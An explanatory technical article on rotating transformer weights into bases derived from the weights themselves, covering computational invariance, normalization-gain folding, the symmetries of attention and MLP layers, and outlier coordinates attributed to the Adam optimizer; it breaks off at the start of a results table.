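# Canonical-basis transformation of transformer weights: how it is done and how to test whether the axes mean anything

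## What it means to rewrite a model in axes taken from its own weights

A canonical-basis transformation rewrites a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, so that its internal numbers refer to a new set of axes. A transformer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. These coordinates depend on the choice of axes, and that choice is free for a large part of the network. If you rotate the axes and adjust the weights (the numbers fixed by training) to match, the outputs stay the same. A canonical-basis transformation uses this freedom to choose axes computed from the weights themselves, usually through a factorization called the singular value decomposition.

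Training may leave the original axes in a partly accidental position, and researchers hope that axes reflecting how the weights act will be easier to interpret. *The Hidden Geometry of Transformer Weights* (2026), a preprint of 3 June, describes a "canonical-basis realignment" as lossless, presents a structure that maps the entire model to axes, and also claims compression. The ingredients are older. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists earlier research that decomposes transformer weight matrices with the singular value decomposition, including work from 2022 in which Millidge and Black related the resulting directions in attention heads to the model's output vocabulary.

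### The parts of a transformer that the axes touch

A language model first splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector of d numbers for each. Its layers then revise that vector one after another. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. The value of d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones.

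Each layer adds to the stream h rather than overwriting it. The layer multiplies h by a read matrix A, computes z from the result Ah, and uses a write matrix B to update the stream to h + Bz. In this field, "reading" and "writing" refer only to multiplying by A and by B.

An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. It has three read matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and one write matrix, W_O. Elhage and colleagues multiply these in pairs. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, turns the streams of two tokens into a score for how strongly one attends to the other. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from the attended token. Both are d-by-d matrices, but everything a head reads passes through a much narrower space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so most directions in the stream have no effect on any given head.

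The other main component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Its read matrix W_in produces a list of numbers from the stream, typically four times as many as the stream has. A nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and the resulting numbers are the neurons. A write matrix W_out then maps the neurons to a vector that is added to the stream. At the start of the model, the embedding matrix W_E writes the first vector for each token. At the end, the unembedding matrix W_U reads the last vector and gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

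Before a layer reads, the model rescales the stream to keep its size under control. There are two common recipes:

- LayerNorm: subtract the mean m of the d coordinates, divide by their standard deviation s, multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain and add a learned bias, giving γ ⊙ (h − m)/s + β, where ⊙ means coordinate by coordinate.
- RMSNorm: skip the mean and divide by the root mean square instead, giving γ ⊙ h/RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d).

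*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes LayerNorm geometrically. Subtracting the mean projects the stream onto the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and the division then places it on a sphere of radius √d. Rotating the axes doesn't affect the division, because rotation preserves lengths. The gains γ are a problem, though, because each applies to one coordinate. The usual remedy is gain folding, which multiplies the gains into the next read matrix, so that A becomes A·diag(γ) and the normalization step has no per-coordinate factors left.

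### Turning the axes

A basis is a set of axes from which every point gets its coordinates. On a town map with the railway station at the origin, a church 3 km east and 4 km north of the station has coordinates (3, 4). If we turn the grid around the station, leaving the town where it is, until the first axis points at the church, the church's coordinates become (5, 0). The church is still 5 km from the station, and the distances and angles between all the other buildings stay the same.

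The columns of a matrix Q are the new axes expressed in the old coordinates, here (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The new coordinates of a point h after the turn are Qᵀh. In a transformer, Q is a d-by-d orthogonal matrix, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity. Reflections also satisfy this condition, and "rotation" will include them.

When the coordinates are turned, the matrices that read them must be turned too. For example, the single-row read matrix A = (2, 1), applied to the church's original coordinates (3, 4), gives 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. On the turned grid, the church is at (5, 0) and the matching matrix is AQ = (2, −1), which gives 2·5 − 1·0 = 10 again. A write matrix B becomes QᵀB, so that what it adds is in the new coordinates. These changes keep the outputs the same, although the exact conditions for a real transformer take more care.

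The trick fails wherever a nonlinear function acts on coordinates one at a time. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes so that the first one points along (1, −1), the same point has coordinates (√2, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the result depends on the axes. A nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately in this way, which gives the neurons what interpretability researchers call a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture or the training singles out, so that its axes differ statistically from random directions.

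In theory, the residual stream has no privileged basis, because every layer accesses it through a full linear map. In practice, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a few of the stream's original coordinates carry extreme values, which random directions would not. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the optimizer used in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether an axis represents a feature of the input, but doesn't guarantee that any axis does.

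### The singular value decomposition as a list of instructions

Any real matrix A factors as A = UΣVᵀ. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the columns v₁, v₂, … of V. Σ is zero except along its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses the decomposition to split attention heads and MLP layers into sums of simple mappings, and the sum is the easiest way to see what the formula does:

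Ah = σ₁(v₁ᵀh)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀh)u₂ + …

Each term is an instruction. Measure how far h extends along vᵢ, multiply by σᵢ, and output that much of the direction uᵢ. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) interprets the OV matrices of attention heads in CLIP, a model of images and text, in this way: a direction that the head reads, a strength, and a direction that it writes. (That paper treats vectors as rows, so U and V trade places.)

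There are infinitely many ways to break a matrix into read-scale-write terms. The singular value decomposition is the one in which the read directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. A stretches v₁ more than any other direction, v₂ more than any other direction perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The matrix A = (2, 1) from the town map stretches (2, 1)/√5 by a factor of √5 and gives zero for the direction perpendicular to it. With those two directions as axes, the matrix becomes (√5, 0), so only the first coordinate affects the reading.

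The same happens with full-size matrices. The v-directions of a read matrix A lie in the residual stream, so V can serve as the rotation Q. A then becomes AV = UΣ, whose columns are perpendicular and have the singular values as their lengths, in descending order. For a write matrix, the u-directions lie in the stream. For an OV matrix, both sets of directions do, and they generally differ, so someone has to choose between them.

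### The procedure, and what "canonical" means in it

The first step is to compute d perpendicular directions in the residual stream from one or more chosen weight matrices, usually by a singular value decomposition. These directions become the columns of Q. After the normalization gains are folded into the read matrices, AQ replaces every read matrix A and QᵀB replaces every write matrix B, from the embedding to the unembedding. Q must be the same throughout because all the layers add to one shared stream. The last step is to inspect the new coordinates to see which tokens each one promotes, which inputs make it large, and how altering it changes the output.

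| Matrix | Shape | Role | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E | d × vocabulary | write | QᵀW_E |
| Query, key and value W_Q, W_K, W_V | head width × d | read | W_Q Q, W_K Q, W_V Q |
| Attention output W_O | d × head width | write | QᵀW_O |
| MLP input W_in | neurons × d | read | W_in Q |
| MLP output W_out | d × neurons | write | QᵀW_out |
| Unembedding W_U | vocabulary × d | read | W_U Q |

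(The subscript in W_Q stands for "query" and has nothing to do with the rotation Q.)

The name "canonical-basis transformation" can be confusing because the transformation moves away from the axes usually called canonical. In linear algebra, "canonical basis" commonly means the standard axes (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. For a transformer, these give the standard coordinates, the d numbers of the stream as the trained model stores them. Interpretability papers often follow that usage. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) calls the standard coordinates canonical and an axis halfway between two of them part of a "non-canonical basis". In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues also mean the stored coordinates when they ask how canonical a model's axes are.

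Its sense of the word comes from another mathematical practice, using a fixed rule to choose one representative from a family of equivalent objects. For example, infinitely many pairs of positive numbers have the product 16, but only 4 and 4 satisfy the rule that the two must be equal. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies this rule to pairs of weight matrices B and A when only their product BA matters, rescaling them to equal size. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026) does something similar for small networks used in physics, using a matrix factorization and a sign convention to settle what the factorization leaves open.

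For the residual stream, the equivalent objects are all the rotated versions of one model. Suppose someone has already rotated the model by an unknown rotation R, so that A is now AR. The singular directions rotate too, from V to RᵀV, so the rewritten matrix is AR·RᵀV = AV, the same as it would have been without R. A basis is canonical in this sense if its rule gives the same result however the model was rotated beforehand. The standard coordinates are not canonical, because the matrix written in them changes from A to AR.

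### Equivalence, uniqueness and meaning

The claim that a model has been rewritten losslessly in canonical, interpretable axes combines three claims: the rewritten model is equivalent to the original, the rule for choosing the axes determines them uniquely, and the axes mean something. Each needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true while another is false.

Algebra establishes that the rewritten model is equivalent to the original, and a numerical check catches mistakes and rounding errors. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a form of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, then multiplied every read matrix by a random rotation and every write matrix by its transpose. The test loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 and changed by far less than it does between training runs with different random seeds. This is good evidence that the two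 models are equivalent, but no evidence that the new axes are worth examining, since they were chosen at random.

Uniqueness is a further requirement, which a random rotation fails because it gives different axes on every draw. Unique axes don't guarantee equivalence, however. If the gains γ are left unfolded, a singular value decomposition still gives definite axes, but a model rotated into them will generally give different outputs. The calculation with R shows that the rule undoes a rotation of one fixed set of weights, apart from signs and ties between equal singular values. Whether two separately trained models end up with matching axes is an empirical question. *Polymorphism Is Rotation (2026)* compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and concluded that to a first approximation their stored coordinate systems differ by a random rotation. A weights-based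 rule might remove that difference, but only if the runs have learned much the same weights apart from the rotation.

Meaning is the hardest of the three to establish. Decomposing a read matrix of random numbers gives axes as definite as those of a trained model, and the rewriting is exact, but the axes have no meaning. The decomposition ranks directions by how strongly a matrix stretches them, and we need an extra hypothesis to say that strongly stretched directions match concepts a person could name. There is some reason to doubt this in advance, because a rotation supplies exactly d perpendicular axes, whereas the 2022 toy models of Elhage and colleagues could store five features in two dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If language models do this on a large scale, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. A direction can also be meaningful without being chosen by a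 rule about weights. For example, one can find a gender direction in word vectors by subtracting "woman" from "man".

Recurrence across models is not enough to show that an axis means anything. de Varda and colleagues distinguish convergence, where independently trained systems share an axis, from content, where the axis tracks a property such as sentiment or grammatical number. They test convergence by matching a model's coordinates to those of other models, and content by matching them to labelled linguistic features, then repeat each match after a random rotation. For the standard coordinates of 12 language models, both comparisons favour the original axes on average, but the margin can be small. The mean correlation between models is 0.27 before the rotation and 0.25 after it. Coordinate systems can share a small component like this and still look randomly rotated to a first approximation.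 Axes computed from weights must pass the same kind of comparison, against directions that the rule did not select. Showing that the model uses an axis also requires experiments that change the coordinate and measure the effect on the output.

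## Which changes of coordinates leave the model's output unchanged

Rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's output unchanged if the same rotation applies from the embedding to the unembedding, every matrix and bias that reads from or writes to the stream changes to match, and the normalization layers do not depend on the choice of axes. Trained models usually fail the last condition as stored, but a short preparation fixes that. Physicists call this kind of redundancy, where many descriptions represent the same thing, a gauge freedom. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) argues that the usual way of writing down a transformer removes only part of this freedom.

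### One layer, line by line

Take RMSNorm without gains, N(h) = h/RMS(h). RMS(h) is the length of h divided by √d, and a rotation preserves length:

‖Qᵀh‖² = (Qᵀh)ᵀ(Qᵀh) = hᵀQQᵀh = hᵀh = ‖h‖²

The denominator is therefore the same before and after the rotation, so N(Qᵀh) = QᵀN(h). Rotating and then normalizing gives the same vector as normalizing and then rotating. (Implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. It makes no difference here, because the sum still depends only on length.)

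Now suppose that a layer receives Qᵀh where the original model had h.

1. Normalization gives QᵀN(h).
2. The rewritten read matrix gives AQ·QᵀN(h) = A N(h), because QQᵀ is the identity.
3. The nonlinear part of the layer gets exactly the numbers it got in the original model, so it computes the same z.
4. The rewritten write matrix gives QᵀBz.
5. Adding this to the stream gives Qᵀh + QᵀBz = Qᵀ(h + Bz).

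The result is the original model's new stream, rotated by the same Q, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The rotation begins at the embedding, where QᵀW_E writes rotated vectors, and ends at the unembedding, where W_U Q cancels it. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) points out that Q doesn't need to commute with the nonlinear function, because it cancels before that function acts. The neurons' inputs are therefore unchanged, so it doesn't matter that ReLU depends on the axes.

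*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for compressing language models, calls this property computational invariance and proves it. If a transformer's blocks are connected by gain-free RMSNorm, the replacements tabulated earlier, from QᵀW_E to W_U Q, give an equivalent network for any orthogonal Q. (The paper treats vectors as rows, so its transposes appear in different places.) The theorem also covers biases. A bias added after a read matrix or the unembedding stays the same, while a bias b added after a write matrix becomes Qᵀb.

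*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training methods, extends the rules to learned position embeddings. A model adds these to the stream at the start, so they rotate like the token embeddings.

Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block instead of one shared Q, because the directions with the most activity differed between blocks. To keep h and Bz in matching coordinates, they had to insert an extra matrix, Q_{ℓ+1}ᵀQ_ℓ in column notation, into the skip connection around each block. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but changes its architecture, because no existing weight matrix can absorb the extra d-by-d multiplication. The coordinates also change meaning from block to block.

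Gong and colleagues rotated the weights of a randomly initialized transformer of about a million parameters and recorded the largest change in its next-token probabilities. One shared rotation caused essentially no change, while an independent random rotation for each matrix caused a significant one. Replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm and keeping the shared rotation caused only a very small change. That last result is weak evidence about trained models, because the gains in a freshly initialized model normally all equal one, and unequal gains are most of what makes LayerNorm depend on the axes.

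### Folding the gains and absorbing the mean

The town map shows why the gains must be folded into the read matrix before the rotation. The church is at (3, 4), the read matrix is A = (2, 1), and the gains are γ = (3, 1). Leaving out the division by the RMS, which is the same throughout, the original reading is 2·(3·3) + 1·(1·4) = 22. On the rotated grid, the church is at (5, 0) and AQ is (2, −1). If the gains have not been folded in and are applied along the new axes, the reading is 2·(3·5) − 1·0 = 30 instead of 22.

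After folding, the read matrix A·diag(γ) is (6, 1), its rotated version is (4.4, −4.2), and the reading is 4.4·5 = 22 again. Folding is exact because matrix multiplication is associative: A(diag(γ)N(h)) = (A diag(γ))N(h). Each set of gains has to go into every matrix applied to that normalization layer's output, whether those are the query, key and value matrices of one block, the input matrices of an MLP, or the unembedding. Many models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, but the final gains belong only in the unembedding, so these models generally need two separate matrices after folding.

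LayerNorm takes two more steps. Subtracting the mean is a multiplication by the matrix M = I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and since the standard deviation of h is the RMS of Mh, LayerNorm equals γ ⊙ N(Mh) + β. A general rotation doesn't commute with M, because M treats the all-ones direction differently from all the others. But M is linear, so

M(h + Bz) = Mh + MBz

and Ashkboos and colleagues use this to move the subtraction upstream. They replace W_E with MW_E and every write matrix B with MB (write biases need the same treatment). Everything that enters the stream then has mean zero, so the stream does too, and there is nothing left to subtract when a layer reads it. The learned bias β moves downstream, into the bias of the next read matrix:

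A(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (A diag(γ))n + (Aβ + b)

This leaves RMSNorm without gains, so the theorem applies. The conversion removes the stored stream's component along the all-ones direction, but no layer could use that component anyway. Alternatively, one can fold in the gains and biases but keep the mean subtraction. The allowed rotations are then those that map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative, and they can rotate the other d − 1 dimensions freely.

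### Why the change has to be a rotation

Without normalization, changing coordinates with any invertible matrix T leaves the model's output unchanged. The stream h becomes T⁻¹h, a read matrix A becomes AT, and a write matrix B becomes T⁻¹B. Each read then gives the same result as before, because AT·T⁻¹h = Ah. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025) prove this for the read matrices of attention in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*. In a transformer without normalization layers, they choose T so that one layer's query matrix, if it is invertible, becomes the identity and can be left out.

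RMSNorm rules this out because a general T changes lengths by amounts that depend on direction. Suppose the town also has a school at (4, 3), which is 5 km from the station, like the church. Doubling the first coordinate moves the church to (6, 4) and the school to (8, 3), which are about 7.2 and 8.5 km from the station. RMSNorm would then divide the two points by different numbers instead of the same one. A read matrix is the same for every token, so it can't correct a difference that varies between tokens.

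The only matrices that leave the model's output unchanged are those that change every length by the same factor, which are rotations multiplied by one overall scale. The scale matters little because RMSNorm removes it, apart from the effect of the small constant under the root. The restriction to rotations matters more for interpretation. If a model represents two concepts by directions 60 degrees apart, a general invertible matrix could give each its own axis, but a rotation can't, because it keeps the directions 60 degrees apart and the axes are perpendicular.

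### What the gains allow if they stay in place

Folding the gains is optional, and a model that keeps them allows far less freedom in changing coordinates. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works out how much freedom remains. Its practical aim is to carry objects that refer to particular coordinates, such as a list of important dimensions, from one version of a model to another. The theorem covers changes that leave every normalization layer in its original form, with one gain per coordinate.

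For RMSNorm models with generic gains, the allowed rotations are exactly the signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and can flip the sign of any of them. A signed permutation matrix has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, in each row and column. For d coordinates there are 2^d·d! such matrices, and none of them mixes two coordinates. LayerNorm models allow only permutations, optionally with every sign flipped at once.

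The proof is short. Write Γ for diag(γ). In the rotated model, some new diagonal matrix Γ′ has to do the job that Γ did, so that

Γ′N(Qᵀh) = QᵀΓN(h) for every h.

Since N(Qᵀh) = QᵀN(h), this requires Γ′ = QᵀΓQ, and so QᵀΓQ must be diagonal. Multiplying by Q gives ΓQ = QΓ′. For the entry of Q in row i and column j, this means

(γᵢ − γ′ⱼ)Qᵢⱼ = 0.

If all the gains differ, γ′ⱼ can equal at most one of them, so column j has at most one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1 because the column has length one. The turned town map fails this test because, with gains 3 and 1, the off-diagonal entries of QᵀΓQ are −0.96, and the normalization layer stores only one gain per coordinate. RMSNorm allows any coordinate's sign to be flipped, since the gain multiplies the flipped coordinate just as it did before. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which changes when only some signs are flipped. For example,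 flipping the second coordinate of (3, 4) changes the mean from 3.5 to −0.5, and subtracting the new mean doesn't give the old result with one sign flipped. Flipping every coordinate reverses the mean as well, so that works as long as β also changes sign.

Gains are generic if no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalization layer that shares the stream, since only coordinates tied in all of those layers can mix. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models from the Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Single layers had ties involving up to 345 coordinates, but no pair was tied in all the layers. The theorem is consistent with computational invariance because folding sets every gain to one, which ties all the coordinates in every layer and allows every rotation. The canonical-basis transformation uses this freedom to rotate, which exists only after the gains are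 folded.

Sweeney also tested the permitted changes on seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the LayerNorm model BERT-base, and compared the logits (the raw output scores) on a handful of short inputs. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest difference was 0.000128, which is rounding error. As controls, Sweeney made two forbidden changes. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed the logits by up to 105.8. Adding biases to the outputs of TinyLlama's first layer without rotating those biases changed them by up to 10.1. A few inputs are enough because a mistake in the algebra usually shows up at once. The controls confirm the rules for signs and biases, but the claim that nothing beyond a signed permutation works depends on the proof.

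A folded and rotated model gives the same outputs as the original, but it generally won't learn in the same way if training continues with Adam. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight separately. A signed permutation only reorders these averages, but Sweeney notes that a dense rotation would require off-diagonal entries that Adam doesn't store.

### Freedom inside the attention heads

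Each head has a coordinate system of its own in the narrow space between its read and write matrices. With q = W_Q x for the token that attends and k = W_K y for the token it attends to, the attention score depends on qᵀk. For any invertible matrix G of the head's width, replace W_Q with GW_Q and W_K with G⁻ᵀW_K, where G⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Then

(Gq)ᵀ(G⁻ᵀk) = qᵀGᵀG⁻ᵀk = qᵀk.

The value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way. A head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and averaging is linear, so replacing W_V with GW_V and W_O with W_O G⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both this change and the one for queries and keys, along with a reordering of the heads. Neither matrix change has to be a rotation, because standard attention doesn't normalize anything between the two matrices of a pair.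 Some recent models do normalize queries and keys, which removes much of this freedom. The QK and OV matrices stay the same under all these changes, since G cancels inside each product.

Models often use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values to save memory. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing weights in fewer bits, rotates the values in these models and notes that all query heads in a group must use the same rotation.

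Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use, restrict the query–key freedom much further. RoPE groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed θⱼ for each pair. The score between tokens at a distance τ becomes qᵀR(τ)k, where R(τ) turns the j-th pair by τθⱼ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which changes survive. If queries change by G and keys by G′, then

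GᵀR(τ)G′ = R(τ) for every τ.

At τ = 0 there is no rotation, so the equation gives G′ = G⁻ᵀ as before. Substituting this back into the equation shows that G must commute with R(τ) at every distance τ. If we treat each pair of coordinates as one complex number, R(τ) multiplies the j-th number by e^{iτθⱼ}. When the speeds θⱼ all differ, G must multiply each complex number by a fixed nonzero complex number, so each pair can rotate and scale separately, but different pairs can't mix. For a head of width 128, this cuts the free parameters from 16,384 to 128. If m of the speeds are equal, those m pairs can mix through any invertible complex m-by-m matrix.

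*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) gives the same group for RoPE, as do Wang and Wang (2026) in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*. Wang and Wang also find that the value–output freedom is unchanged, since RoPE doesn't act on the values. Because RoPE restricts changes to the queries and keys, *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), another method for low-precision storage, can build a dense rotation of the values into the weights but has to apply the one for queries and keys while the model runs, after RoPE.

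### Freedom among the MLP neurons

Neurons allow the fewest changes of coordinates. They can be reordered if the rows of W_in, their biases and the columns of W_out are reordered in the same way. Whether they can be rescaled depends on the nonlinear function. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so dividing its column of W_out by c restores the result. GELU and SiLU, which are smooth functions similar to ReLU, don't have this property, and none of the three allows a neuron's sign to be flipped.

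Many current models have gated MLPs, which compute

W_out(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

In a gated MLP, σ acts only on the gate. Sweeney shows that each row of W_up can be multiplied by any nonzero number, including a negative one, if the matching column of W_out is divided by the same number. Neurons still can't be mixed without changing the output. *GaugeQuant* explains that σ and the product ⊙ both act on each coordinate separately, so neither commutes with a rotation that mixes coordinates.

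A rotation of the residual stream acts on the columns of W_in, while changes among neurons act on the rows, so we can apply both, in either order. Every neuron's activation and every attention pattern is exactly the same after the rotation as before. A canonical-basis transformation therefore can't make a neuron more or less interpretable. It changes only the description of what the neuron reads and writes.

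### Is there a complete list?

Wang and Wang claim to have a complete list of the changes that preserve the output. For standard multi-head attention, they prove that, under generic conditions, the symmetry group consists exactly of invertible changes within each head's query–key and value–output pairs, combined with reorderings of the heads. They extend this to whole models by taking the product of one such group per layer. That product omits rotation of the residual stream, which also preserves the output, as the derivation above shows.

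The two results are compatible if "complete" refers to attention with the stream's coordinates held fixed, but the word is too strong for whole models. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a companion paper by the same authors, supports that reading by describing the result as a characterization of the head-wise symmetries of multi-head attention. A head-wise change preserves a layer's function from stream to stream, but a rotation of the stream changes that function in every layer, from F(h) to QᵀF(Qh), and preserves only the combination of all the layers with the embedding and unembedding. A product of separate groups, each preserving its own layer, therefore can't contain such rotations, or Sweeney's signed permutations, which work even with the gains in place.

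Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model of 110 million parameters. Twelve layers with twelve heads of width 64 would give 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648, which fits. The omitted rotation of the stream would add 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 more at width 768, the usual width for such a model, once the stream's normalization has been converted. Their experiments on GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters don't test whether they left out valid changes. Valid changes preserved the outputs to machine precision and invalid ones caused large errors, but the failure of some changes doesn't show that no other kind succeeds.

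Changing coordinates inside a head also affects the choice of axes, even though it leaves the residual stream unchanged. Replacing W_V with GW_V generally changes the singular directions of W_V, including those that lie in the stream, but not those of the OV matrix. A rule that takes its axes from W_V alone can therefore choose different axes for two sets of weights that compute the same function.

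| Space | Allowed changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stream, no normalization | Any invertible matrix | The read matrices undo it |
| Stream, RMSNorm, gains folded | Any rotation, and one overall scale | Normalization depends only on length |
| Stream, LayerNorm, gains and biases folded, mean absorbed | The same | The model now uses gain-free RMSNorm |
| Stream, LayerNorm, gains and biases folded, mean subtraction kept | Rotations that keep the all-ones direction, up to sign | Mean subtraction singles out that direction |
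| Stream, RMSNorm, generic gains in place | Signed permutations | Diagonal gains must stay diagonal |
| Stream, LayerNorm, generic gains in place | Permutations, with one global sign | Separate sign flips alter the mean |
| Queries and keys of a head, no RoPE | Any invertible matrix G, with G⁻ᵀ for the keys | Only the product qᵀk matters |
| Queries and keys of a head, RoPE | One angle and one scale for each coordinate pair | The change must commute with the position-dependent turning |
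| Values and outputs of a head | Any invertible matrix, with its inverse in W_O | Averaging is linear |
| MLP neurons, ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | ReLU preserves positive factors |
| MLP neurons, GELU or SiLU, no gate | Reordering | The function acts on each neuron separately |
| MLP neurons, gated | Reordering, and nonzero rescaling of W_up | The factor bypasses the nonlinear function |

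## What the standard coordinates already carry before any rotation

A transformer can work equally well in any rotated coordinates, but the stored ones may still be special after training. This is worth checking before any rotation, because a dense rotation, which mixes every old coordinate into every new one, breaks up any alignment the old coordinates had. For example, a value of 40 on one coordinate of a 1,600-dimensional stream becomes a value of about 1 in magnitude on each new coordinate, since 40/√1600 = 1. Rotating back recovers the 40, but someone who inspects only the new coordinates will miss it. If single stored coordinates already correspond to concepts, a canonical basis has to do better than they do to be worth the trouble.

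### Outlier dimensions

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. A large feature that points in a random direction should spread over many coordinates, so Elhage and colleagues investigated these outliers in their 2023 study of privileged bases. They examined a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream and counted any value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier. Over a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer produced at least one outlier.

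The cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis, which shows how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. For the stream h of a single token, with m the mean of its d coordinates, the kurtosis is

κ = [(1/d) Σᵢ (hᵢ − m)⁴] / [(1/d) Σᵢ (hᵢ − m)²]²

The fourth power makes large deviations count far more than small ones. Evenly spread values give 1.8, a normal distribution gives 3, and a vector with a single nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 gives about 1,278. (Some papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis".)

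In a basis with no special status, κ should be close to 3. One way to pick a random direction in d dimensions is to draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution and rescale the resulting vector to length one. So if every feature points in a random direction relative to the axes, each feature's coordinates look like normal draws. The stream is a weighted sum of features, and sums of normal variables are normal, so its coordinates also look like normal draws, for which κ is 3.

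Elhage and colleagues averaged κ over many tokens and found values far above 3. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, κ fell to almost exactly 3. The rotation changed only the axes, so the high κ is specific to the stored coordinates.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the basis is privileged, but a privileged basis can also have a kurtosis of 3. If every coordinate stood for exactly one concept and the strengths of the concepts followed a bell curve, the axes would be perfectly meaningful and the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues think this case is unlikely in practice because many features seem to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

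### Where the outliers come from

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, since it treats coordinates individually. Another was rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, which might favour keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues trained three more models to test these ideas. One was the single-gain RMSNorm model that they later rotated. The other two put fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, so the layers and the stream used different coordinates. The "shared rotation" model used the same rotation everywhere, while the "independent rotations" model used a different one for each read and write.

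| Training run | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates where the layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm baseline | Far above 3 | Same coordinates |
| RMSNorm with one gain | Far above 3, perhaps higher than the baseline | Same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3, like the baseline |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly raised, mainly in early layers |

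All three models performed about as well as the baseline, so a transformer doesn't need outliers on its stream coordinates to train well. The RMSNorm run shows that outliers can arise without LayerNorm. The rotation runs make rounding error an unlikely cause, because forcing the layers to work in unrelated coordinates did no harm. The same runs also show that outliers form in the coordinates where the layers compute, and mostly when all the layers share those coordinates.

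That left Adam as the most likely remaining cause. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of that component's size, so its steps depend on the axes. Suppose the first gradient on the town map is (3, 4). Leaving aside the minus sign and the step size, gradient descent moves along (3, 4), while Adam moves along (1, 1). On the turned grid the same gradient is (5, 0), and Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Gradient descent moves in the same direction on both grids, but Adam doesn't. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) sorts optimizers by this property for a model that is a product of two matrices. Gradient descent, momentum and the newer optimizers Muon and Shampoo take the same steps however the axes are rotated, while Adam and the related RMSProp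 do not.

Elhage and colleagues had identified Adam only by ruling out other causes, so another mechanism might still have been responsible. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested Adam directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They conclude that Adam is the primary cause of the privileged basis.

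Larger experiments support a weaker conclusion. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters and introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes the Adam step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They also changed softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. Ordinary softmax forces the weights to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy tends to put its weight on the first token. Their version lets the total fall below one.

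| Optimizer | RMSNorm gains | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
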